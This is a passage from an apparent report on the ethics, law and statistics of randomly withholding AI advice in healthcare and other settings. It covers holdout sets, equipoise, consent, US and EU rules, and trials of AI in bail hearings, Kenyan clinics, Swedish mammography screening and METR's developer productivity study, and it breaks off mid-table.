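The argument for a holdout set is instead that using the score for everyone now harms everyone later, because it leaves the whole population with an outdated or wrongly refitted score. A holdout set confines most of the loss to a few people, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that hospitals have an ethical duty at least to consider one. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, an outdated score led to 1,000 additional cases of disease, compared with 195 when the hospital withheld the score from 5,000 people.

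Some may object that the hospital is using those 5,000 people for the benefit of others. One reply is that, before the draw, the lottery lowers everyone's expected risk. Each person has a 5% chance of being in the holdout set, where the added risk is 2%, and a 95% chance of being outside it, where the added risk is 0.1%. The average added risk is about 0.2%, compared with 1% under the outdated score, so everyone has a selfish reason to accept the lottery.

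But this reply works only if the people who take the risk can also benefit. Scotland's health service recalculates its SPARRA scores for emergency admissions every month, so someone who goes without a score this year could benefit from a better one for years afterwards. A pregnant woman in a holdout set for pre-eclampsia gains nothing from the improved score unless she becomes pregnant again. She may benefit from earlier holdout sets, but women in the first set have no earlier one to benefit from.

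Miller and Brody would accept the aim of helping future patients, but only within the limits set by protecting participants. Even a small risk requires a study valuable enough to justify it, and some risks are unacceptable however valuable the study is. For holdout sets, the number of future patients can therefore affect how many people go without the score, but not how much risk any one of them may face.

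Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly concede that their formula assumes leaving one person without a score does only finite harm. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without, the harm is in effect infinite, and the hospital has to accept a less accurate score. They consider holdout sets easier to defend when the outcome is not life-threatening and doctors usually recognize it anyway, as with tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections.

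*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets* applies this distinction to two real scores. It argues that a holdout set is defensible for SPARRA, because emergency admission within a year is not an immediate danger and the score is only a small part of a family doctor's decision. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, it calls a holdout set a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent. Updating the score would also bring more benefit in sepsis, because an inaccurate score does more harm there, but the paper does not accept this as a reason to expose seriously ill people to the risk.

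That verdict assumes the sepsis model helps patients, which its poor result in the independent test puts in doubt. If nobody knows whether the alerts help, a trial that withholds them to find out could satisfy clinical equipoise, but a holdout set for refitting a model whose alerts were already shown to save lives could not satisfy it.

### How equipoise fades as results arrive

Suppose 70% of patients succeed with an AI's advice, and doctors agree that the rate without it is either 65% or 75%. One doctor is 80% sure that the advice helps, and another is 80% sure that it harms. The table shows how both should update their beliefs if 65% of patients succeed without the advice.

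| Cases withheld | Believer's probability that the advice helps | Doubter's probability that the advice helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 87% | 29% |
| 60 | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | 98% | 75% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 97% |

The believer has a preference from the start, so Fried's standard would keep that doctor's patients out of the lottery. The doubter begins to favor the advice after about 56 withheld cases. If these two doctors represent the profession, clinical equipoise ends at that point, although an ordinary significance test would not yet show a difference. Real doctors would also consider smaller effects possible, so they would take longer to agree.

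Large trials often let only a *data monitoring committee*, independent of the researchers, see the early results. Freedman thinks this keeps a trial free of bias but does not excuse doctors who would otherwise have a duty to look at those results. Under clinical equipoise, they have less reason to worry, because early results too weak to influence the profession do not make the trial unethical. He would stop a trial when the committee believes that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor the losing arm.

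A *stopping rule* sets in advance how strong the evidence must be to end the trial early. Suppose the committee looks at the results five times, at even intervals. Under the Pocock rule, it stops the trial if the p-value is below about 0.016 at any look. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first look, but only below 0.041 at the last. Both rules keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The Pocock rule protects people sooner if withholding the advice does great harm, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule makes a convincing final result more likely. No result would end a holdout set kept only for updating a score, so the hospital should set a limit on the harm it will accept.

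Instead of stopping, some trials shift the odds toward the treatment that seems to be working better. Trials of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, made this practice controversial. In a trial published in 1985, a University of Michigan team used ECMO for newborns whose lungs were failing. The team assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. Each survival added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added one for the other treatment. The first baby received ECMO and survived, the second received conventional care and died, and the next ten all received ECMO and survived. The method spared nearly all the babies from what seemed to be the worse treatment, but it left only one baby in the comparison group.

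Many doctors were not convinced. A team in Boston then randomized babies until four had died in one group, then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of ten babies died with conventional care and none of nine with ECMO. If the treatments had been equally good, the chance of all four deaths falling in the conventional group would have been about 5%. Of the next 20 babies, who all received ECMO, 19 survived. British doctors still disagreed, and a trial in Britain assigned 185 babies to the two treatments at even odds. By the time it stopped early, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 of those 54 would have lived.

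Anyone already convinced by the American results would have thought the British trial wrong from the start, but it was permissible by Freedman's standard because experts still disagreed. The sequence of trials also shows a danger of protecting participants too well. Shifting the odds towards the better arm makes the comparison less precise, and if the result convinces nobody, a later trial may put more people at risk.

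Critics of adaptive assignment object that once the odds favor one arm, the trial should not assign anyone to the other. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* answers that this objection treats the odds as one person's beliefs and assumes that equipoise requires equal probabilities. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, report London's view that equipoise lasts as long as experts outside the trial remain uncertain. They also ask who should confirm equipoise each time a long-running trial adds an arm. A hospital that keeps updating its AI has the same problem, because evidence that one version helps may not apply to the next.

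### Three decisions compared

Suppose a hospital considers withholding advice from three AI systems. If each works as its developer claims, withholding it would have these effects:

| | Dental reminder | Blood pressure drug | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the advice | 65% attend a check-up | 60% have controlled blood pressure after a month | 14% die |
| Without it | 60% attend | 50% have controlled blood pressure | 15% die |
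| Loss per 1,000 people withheld | 50 missed check-ups | 100 people with another month of high blood pressure | 10 deaths |
| Remedy | Another reminder | Change the drug at the next visit | None |

The hospital could keep withholding the reminder from a small group even after the AI has proved useful. Equipoise would no longer hold, but a missed check-up does little harm and people can book another. The group should change regularly so that nobody goes without reminders for years.

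The blood pressure decision is reversible only if someone reviews it. The hospital should exclude patients with dangerously high readings, book everyone's next visit before the draw, and let doctors change the drug sooner if necessary. While experts disagree about whether the AI helps, Freedman's standard allows this lottery. Once they agree that it does, his standard forbids withholding the advice, but Miller and Brody's could still allow a short, low-risk study with consent.

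For the sepsis alert, the hospital must not withhold any of the usual monitoring or treatment. If experts disagree about whether the alert does more good than its false alarms do harm, a trial that randomly withholds it can be ethical. But the trial would need about 19,500 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 14%. If the alert does reduce deaths by that much, about 195 patients in the arm without it will die who would otherwise have lived. A much smaller trial would cause fewer deaths but probably leave the disagreement unresolved, so the hospital should either join others in a large trial or not randomize. If that trial shows that the alert saves lives, no theory of equipoise would permit withholding it from another 1,000 patients just to update the model, because the hospital could foresee that about ten of them would die as a result.

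## Consent, public objection and the law

The usual ethical ground for randomizing is that experts disagree about whether the AI helps. Even then, the people included may have a right to refuse. If a hospital randomizes whether doctors see an AI's advice, it changes what the doctors know and may change how their patients fare, so both groups have an interest in being asked.

### Who has to agree, and how

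US research rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies through an intervention or interaction, or by using identifiable private information (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Both the doctors and the patients can meet this definition. A doctor's agreement does not count as the patient's, because they face different risks. The patient might get worse care, while the doctor might get into trouble if the log shows that they ignored good advice. The hospital can reduce the doctor's risk by keeping individual doctors' results from their managers.

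A hospital can handle consent in four common ways. It can ask each person, enroll everyone who does not opt out, post a general notice so that people who object can go elsewhere, or get permission from a review board to proceed without asking. Each method enrolls a different group of people. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, and the AI's advice raises the success rate by 2 percentage points for the healthier half, who mostly trust the hospital, and by 12 points for the sicker half, who are warier of it. The average effect is 7 points.

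| Consent model | Healthier patients taking part | Sicker patients taking part | Average effect among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | 400 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 4.7 points |
| Opt-out | 475 of 500 | 425 of 500 | 6.7 points |
| General notice | 495 of 500 | 480 of 500 | 6.9 points |
| Waiver | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 7 points |

If patients decide whether to take part before the draw, the two arms are still alike on average, so 4.7 points is a fair estimate for the 550 who agreed but a poor one for everyone else. If the hospital recorded how sick patients were, it could weight the sicker and healthier halves equally and get back to 7 points, but the margin of error would be wider because only 150 sicker patients took part. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how closely patients follow instructions.

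The same bias can arise among doctors. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the trial measures what the advice does for people inclined to follow it. (Some professionals now refuse to work without AI at all.)

Telling people about the randomization can also change the study's result. Patients who know that their doctor may not see the AI's advice might ask for a second opinion, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the study afterwards when disclosing it in advance would distort it. In a hospital, it is usually enough to describe both arms in advance without telling patients which one they are in.

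### Whether people object to experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a decision by someone in charge, such as a hospital director who wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. In one version the director puts the reminders on badges, in another on posters, and in a third randomly assigns patients to doctors with one or the other to see which works better. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was. Across nine topics, including health care, they often approved of using either policy for everyone but disapproved of the experiment comparing them, even when they had no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

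Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such averages can be misleading. Suppose 10% of people object to showing doctors an AI's advice and a different 10% object to withholding it. Then 20% will object to a lottery between the two, even though nobody objects to randomization itself. The right comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the arm they like less.

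Each participant in the original studies had rated only one version, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated this comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original data. In the simulated pairs, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked arm averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The result depends a little on the correlation, and at 0.5 the less-liked arm would average 3.51.

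They did not reanalyze the other two scenarios, where they thought the descriptions themselves gave people reasons to object. For example, unlike a doctor who prescribes one blood pressure drug, a doctor who experiments with two seems unsure how to treat patients and may be running a trial without oversight.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues answered the statistical criticism by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. In five preregistered studies, people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. This is good evidence that the effect isn't just an artifact of averaging, but it doesn't rule out the second criticism. Dietvorst and colleagues had already said that such a design would not fix the problem with the descriptions.

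Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect by directly repeating an original study, but concluded from six modified versions that it was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute this in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, because the modified versions changed several things at once, including the number of questions and the number of hospitals each person rated. The effect seems real in some scenarios, but nobody has established how common it is in others.

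A hospital can learn what its own patients think by asking the same people about each arm of the trial and about random assignment. If they dislike the arm without advice, the hospital should change that arm, for instance by letting doctors request the advice when a patient gets worse. If they accept both arms but not random assignment, an explanation might help. The NIH Collaboratory, which supports trials in ordinary health care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help in finding out, but a hospital can't honestly say this if it is withholding a score already known to work.

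### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

The best-known experiment without specific consent took place on Facebook over one week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 users. The company hid some of the positive posts in some users' feeds and some of the negative posts in others'. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published the results in 2014, treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that users had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

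One defence is that Facebook was already choosing which posts everyone saw without knowing how this affected their mood. On this view, an untested rollout is an experiment without a control group, which exposes everyone to a possible harm and produces no knowledge about it. In a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, Meyer (2019) goes further, arguing that health systems, schools, businesses and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment because they control whether experiments can take place.

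This defence works well against someone who accepts the ordinary feed but objects to measuring its effects, and less well against someone who objects to what one of the arms did. Dietvorst and colleagues put the Facebook case in the second category, along with an experiment in which the dating site OKCupid lied to users about how well they matched a potential date. The defence also doesn't explain why Facebook could not have asked for volunteers. For an AI, it supports a lottery when a hospital would otherwise give untested advice to everyone, but not once the advice has proved helpful.

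Researchers still run experiments on social media without asking users. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a six-country test of advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination. A university review board allowed it without informed consent because the researchers saw only totals, not data about individuals. Seeing only totals protects privacy, but a patient who doesn't get good advice can be harmed even if researchers never learn who the patient is.

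### Who bears the burden

An efficient lottery concentrates on cases where the AI's recommendation is uncertain, and recommendations are often least certain for groups with little data. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority group, and the AI's recommendation is uncertain for 60% of the minority patients and 15% of the others. A lottery limited to uncertain cases would include 600 minority patients and 1,350 others, so the minority group would be 10% of the hospital's patients but 31% of those in the lottery.

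Leaving the minority group out would spare its members the risk, but nobody would learn whether the advice works for them. If the group is included, the hospital cannot equalize both the share of patients who bear the risk and the strength of the evidence. If it withholds the advice from 10% of each group, it gets 100 minority cases and 900 others, and the margin of error for the minority group is about three times as wide. To get 500 withheld cases from each group, it would have to withhold the advice from 50% of the minority patients and under 6% of the others. Pooling cases from several hospitals, or running the lottery for longer in the minority group, would reduce the share of minority patients from whom the advice is withheld.

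Some people also have less power to refuse, such as prisoners and welfare applicants, who can't go elsewhere the way a well-insured patient can change hospitals. Under US rules, review boards should watch for pressure on such people, including children, prisoners and the economically disadvantaged. An organization that intends to use the results everywhere should therefore not run its lottery only where people can't easily leave, such as a public clinic. It should also check whether some groups opt out less because they didn't understand the notice.

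Randomization is easiest to defend when a benefit is scarce. A program with 100 places for 300 equally eligible people has to turn away 200 of them, however it chooses. A lottery gives everyone the same one-in-three chance, and those who miss out provide a comparison group. This argument applies to AI advice when the advice leads to something limited, such as a visit from a specialist nurse. It seldom applies to withholding the advice itself, since showing it to one more doctor costs almost nothing.

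### US research rules

The *Common Rule* is the main set of US regulations on research with human subjects. It covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, along with some other research at institutions that have agreed to follow it. It usually doesn't cover a private lender that tests its own AI with its own money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical investigations of the drugs and medical devices it regulates, whoever funds the investigations.

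HHS tells hospitals to ask four questions, in order, to decide whether the rules apply to an attempt to improve care: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, and, if it isn't, whether HHS funds it or the institution has agreed to have it covered.

The first question, whether a project counts as research, usually matters most. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that uses a lottery only to decide whether to keep its own AI may be doing *quality improvement*, which needs neither review board approval nor consent under these rules. Under guidance from the NIH (2026), the federal medical research agency, an NIH project is probably not research if its goal is immediate improvement at NIH, the intervention is already established elsewhere, and staff will adapt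 the project over time. The guidance also lists as factors whether the project randomizes people and whether it adds to their risk. Randomization therefore makes a project more likely to count as research, but isn't decisive.

The line between research and quality improvement depends largely on purpose. Two hospitals could run identical lotteries that expose patients to the same risk, and only the one that set out to produce general knowledge would need to go through a review board. A hospital that classifies its lottery as quality improvement should still have someone outside the project review it.

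When the Common Rule does apply, a board may waive consent only if the research poses no more than *minimal risk*, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The FDA adopted a similar exception in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), which matters for AI that counts as a medical device.

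A study that randomizes who gets dental reminders would probably qualify for a waiver of consent. If a hospital already uses a sepsis alert that prevents one death per 100 patients, a study that withholds the alert from some patients at random would not qualify. If the hospital has never used the alert, the patients without it get the care they would have had anyway, and a review board might count only the risk that the study adds. The hospital would still have to show that it can't practicably ask for consent.

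These rules may change. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions for some low-risk research. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article critical of the proposal, Gill (2026) reported on September 20 that HHS was still working on it.

### Benefits that the law guarantees

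An agency that is allowed to skip consent still can't withhold something the law guarantees. If a statute entitles every eligible family to a payment, officials can't randomly refuse some of them. They can usually randomize what the law leaves open, such as whether a caseworker sees an AI's advice, who gets an extra reminder, or the order in which staff review optional services. Even then, they should check that randomizing doesn't make anyone's payment late.

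US law allows some experiments with the rules of benefit programs. When state or local officials run or approve such a study, a review board can waive consent if the study would be impracticable without the waiver. The general consent waiver requires that a study pose minimal risk, but Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College doesn't list that among the conditions for this one. Changing the benefit itself requires separate legal authority. For some welfare and health programs, federal officials can suspend certain requirements for a demonstration project.

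In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a New York experiment that imposed work requirements on welfare recipients in selected districts. In *Beno v. Shalala* (1994), another appeals court set aside federal approval of a California experiment that cut welfare payments, because the record did not show that officials had properly considered the objections.

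### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for testing high-risk AI on real people before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include many that judge creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and many medical devices. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extended Article 60 to medical devices and some other regulated products, whose own testing rules still apply. The amendment also postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but not the articles on testing.

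| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Testing in real-world conditions, and consent to it (Articles 60 and 61) | August 2, 2026 |
| Main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| Main requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030 |

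The postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is somewhat unclear how regulators will apply Article 60 until those rules take effect.

A developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Even a year could be too short to study a rare outcome. The sepsis trial described earlier needs about 39,000 patients, so it would have to enroll about 3,250 a month to finish within a year.

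*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires participants to give informed consent before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Uneven withdrawals between arms can bias the estimate, as missing outcomes can, so the analyst should report withdrawals by arm. Law enforcement may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. A lottery seems unlikely to meet that condition, because its purpose is to find out whether one arm is worse.

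People must also be able to reverse and disregard the AI's recommendations and decisions. Advice to a doctor can meet this condition more easily than an automatic action that nobody can undo.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers only tests that developers run before a system goes on the market or into service. A hospital that buys an AI and then randomly withholds its advice from some patients is generally outside Article 60, although national research law, data protection law and medical device rules may still apply. The Act's consent requirement therefore doesn't apply to many of the randomized tests that would check whether an AI in everyday use is helping.

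### What the protocol should settle in advance

Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that ethical guidance becomes enforceable only when a trial's protocol defines thresholds and the actions that follow from them. Otherwise, investigators can decide what counts as a serious problem after seeing the results. Sullivan is writing about AI that acts without a clinician checking each result, but the argument also fits a lottery that withholds advice. For the blood pressure drug in the previous section, a protocol might include these commitments:

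| Question | Commitment |
|---|---|
| When does the lottery pause? | 17 or more of the 1,000 patients without advice need emergency care, when 10 would be normal |
| Who can pause it? | An independent committee, which can restore the advice the same day |
| What if one group does worse? | The hospital stops withholding advice from that group while the committee investigates |
| What if the developer updates the AI? | The committee decides whether patients need new information and whether the comparison must start again |
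| Who pays for extra care? | The hospital, from money set aside before the first draw |

If withholding the advice does no harm, the number of emergencies would still reach the first threshold of 17 by chance about 3% of the time. If withholding it doubles the risk, the number would reach 17 about 78% of the time. A threshold of 14 would detect real harm more often but would also stop about one harmless lottery in seven. In practice, the committee would need a stopping rule with a limit for each check, so that it can act before all 1,000 patients have entered.

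The committee should not include the AI's developer or anyone whose bonus depends on the result. Sullivan also recommends that independent reviewers be able to check whether the trial met its conditions, and that hospitals confirm they have room for follow-up patients before enrolling anyone. Otherwise, a patient whose blood pressure is still high after a month might wait another two months for an appointment.

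When the lottery ends, the hospital should review everyone in the withheld group and offer them whatever the results support. It should also say in advance what happens to anyone who is injured. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants in studies above minimal risk whether compensation is available, but doesn't require them to offer any. Article 60 makes a developer liable under EU and national liability law for damage caused during a test. It may be impossible to prove that withholding advice caused a particular person's injury, since a lottery measures only average effects. A hospital could avoid that dispute by promising to pay for the care of anyone in the withheld group who suffers one of the harms named in the protocol.

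## What trials that withheld AI assistance have found

Researchers have randomly withheld AI assistance in bail hearings, clinic visits, breast cancer screening and programming. All four trials randomized access to the AI's help but not what people did with it, so the results show the effect of the help rather than of the actions it recommended.

### A risk score for bail decisions

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without payment. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A local framework turns these ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyzes interim data from a trial in which the judge saw the ratings and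 recommendation only in randomly selected cases. The judge saw them in 948 cases and decided without them in 943.

Nobody can observe how the people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. The trial can still compare the judge's errors in the two arms, counting it as an error to release someone who then misses court, or to require bail from someone who would have come anyway. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases, and N people in each would miss court if the judge released everyone:

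| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail required | 250 | 260 |
| Released, then missed court | 150 | 135 |
| Given bail, would have missed court | N − 150 | N − 135 |
| Given bail unnecessarily | 400 − N | 395 − N |
| All errors | 550 − N | 530 − N |

N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms apart from chance. It therefore cancels out, and the score prevents 20 errors whatever N is. In general,

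change in error rate = 2 × change in the share released who miss court + change in the share given bail

This works only if the score affects defendants' behavior through the judge's decision alone. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this made them more careful.

In the real trial, the judge's error rate was the same with or without the score, and the score changed few decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, and required bail in about 25% of cases either way. The trial is good evidence that showing the score had little effect in this court, but weak evidence of what would happen if judges paid more attention to it.

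No arm of the trial let the formula decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range for its performance. The uncertainty comes from cases where the formula would have released someone the judge did not. These made up 9.4% of cases in the arm without the score. For missed court dates and violent crime, the range was still narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge. The formula tended to recommend bail for people who would have behaved well without it. The researchers also used the records to evaluate a large language model, which also did worse than the judge.

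Withholding the score seems to have harmed defendants little, since a judge decided every case and made no more errors without the score. The effect of bail itself remained unknown, because the score predicts only what people will do if released without bail.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to include that effect. They distinguish four types of defendant: those who would not be rearrested whatever the judge decides, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would avoid rearrest only if they had to post bail, and those who would be rearrested only if they had to post bail.

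Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, so Imai and colleagues value each decision with a sum in which each term depends on only one potential outcome. This means they need only averages. But they still have to estimate how the people given bail would have behaved without it, and vice versa. Randomly showing the score does not provide these estimates, so they have to assume that they recorded everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome.

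The researchers apply the method to 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah. The assumption is more plausible than usual there because judges made these decisions from electronic files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officer's account of the arrest. The paper is about how to evaluate decisions and does not build a new score for judges.

The Utah data also show that one court's result may not apply to another. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Showing Utah judges the score raised the share of people released without bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. The paper's figures imply that about 16% of defendants were rearrested within two years when the judge had not seen the score and about 17% when the judge had, a difference that chance could easily explain.

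### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited an AI tool that checks her work, telling Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. Two studies have tested whether the tool helps patients on average, though no trial can confirm what would have happened to this child.

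AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. Penda Health first gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 of its clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a quality improvement study of 39,849 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all of them who answered a survey said it improved their care.

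The evidence about patients was weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Agweyu and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomized 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

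These raw rates slightly favor going without the AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The results probably differ because clinicians with the AI saw more of their patients at clinics where failures were common. Some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two arms. At one, 90 patients saw clinicians with the AI and 585 saw clinicians without it.

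The trial therefore neither detected a benefit nor ruled one out. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 2,000 fewer failures, but anything from 5,200 fewer to 400 more is plausible. Running the model costs about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower with it. Penda could reasonably keep the tool on this evidence, but a regulator could not conclude that it makes patients healthier.

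Both studies randomized clinicians, so their main results differ mostly because they measured different things. The later trial also found better notes, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and neither study found a significant difference in how patients fared. Better notes don't necessarily mean better care, because an AI that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the ratings without changing the treatment as much. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the doctors who did the rating saw only the notes.

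Two other things may have hidden a benefit. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians had followed it fully in only about 20%. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians without the AI may already have learned from it.

In the earlier study, the AI ran in shadow mode for the group without AI assistance, so clinicians couldn't see its alerts. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the AI had raised several red alerts. Korom and colleagues say the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw those.

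### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a system in which an AI decides whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helps them find suspicious areas. They randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to check whether women would be no worse off if an AI replaced some of the second readings.

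A cancer that radiologists miss doesn't show up in the records until later, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The first row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
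| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% decrease, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so it passed narrowly, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, emphasizes a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but the difference is based on 75 cases against 89 and could easily be due to chance.

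The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret because AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have made the number of women with cancer about equal in the two groups. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers would have come to light only after the follow-up period or would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment.

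The detection rate rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to remain harmless. This is some evidence against a large amount of unnecessary treatment. Settling the question would require following both groups through later screenings and comparing deaths from breast cancer.

If the extra detections help, about 75 of the roughly 53,000 women in the comparison group missed an earlier diagnosis, though the group received the standard care of the time. The women in the AI group also took a risk, because many of them went without a second human reading before anyone knew whether that was safe.

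### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

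The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, while machine learning experts predicted 38% and economists 39%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. That belief was a claim about how long their work would have taken without AI, and it was wrong on average even though they had worked both with and without it.

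The experiment took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid. Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to experienced people on large, familiar projects and may not apply to other programmers or later AI. The result is also an average, and one participant reports in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that their own estimated change ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so they could not learn from the trial whether AI had helped them.

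METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

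An example shows how this biases the estimate. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours with or without AI, and the other half suit AI so well that they take one hour with it and four without. The change in working time depends on which tasks developers submit and finish:

| Tasks measured | Mean time with AI | Mean time without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
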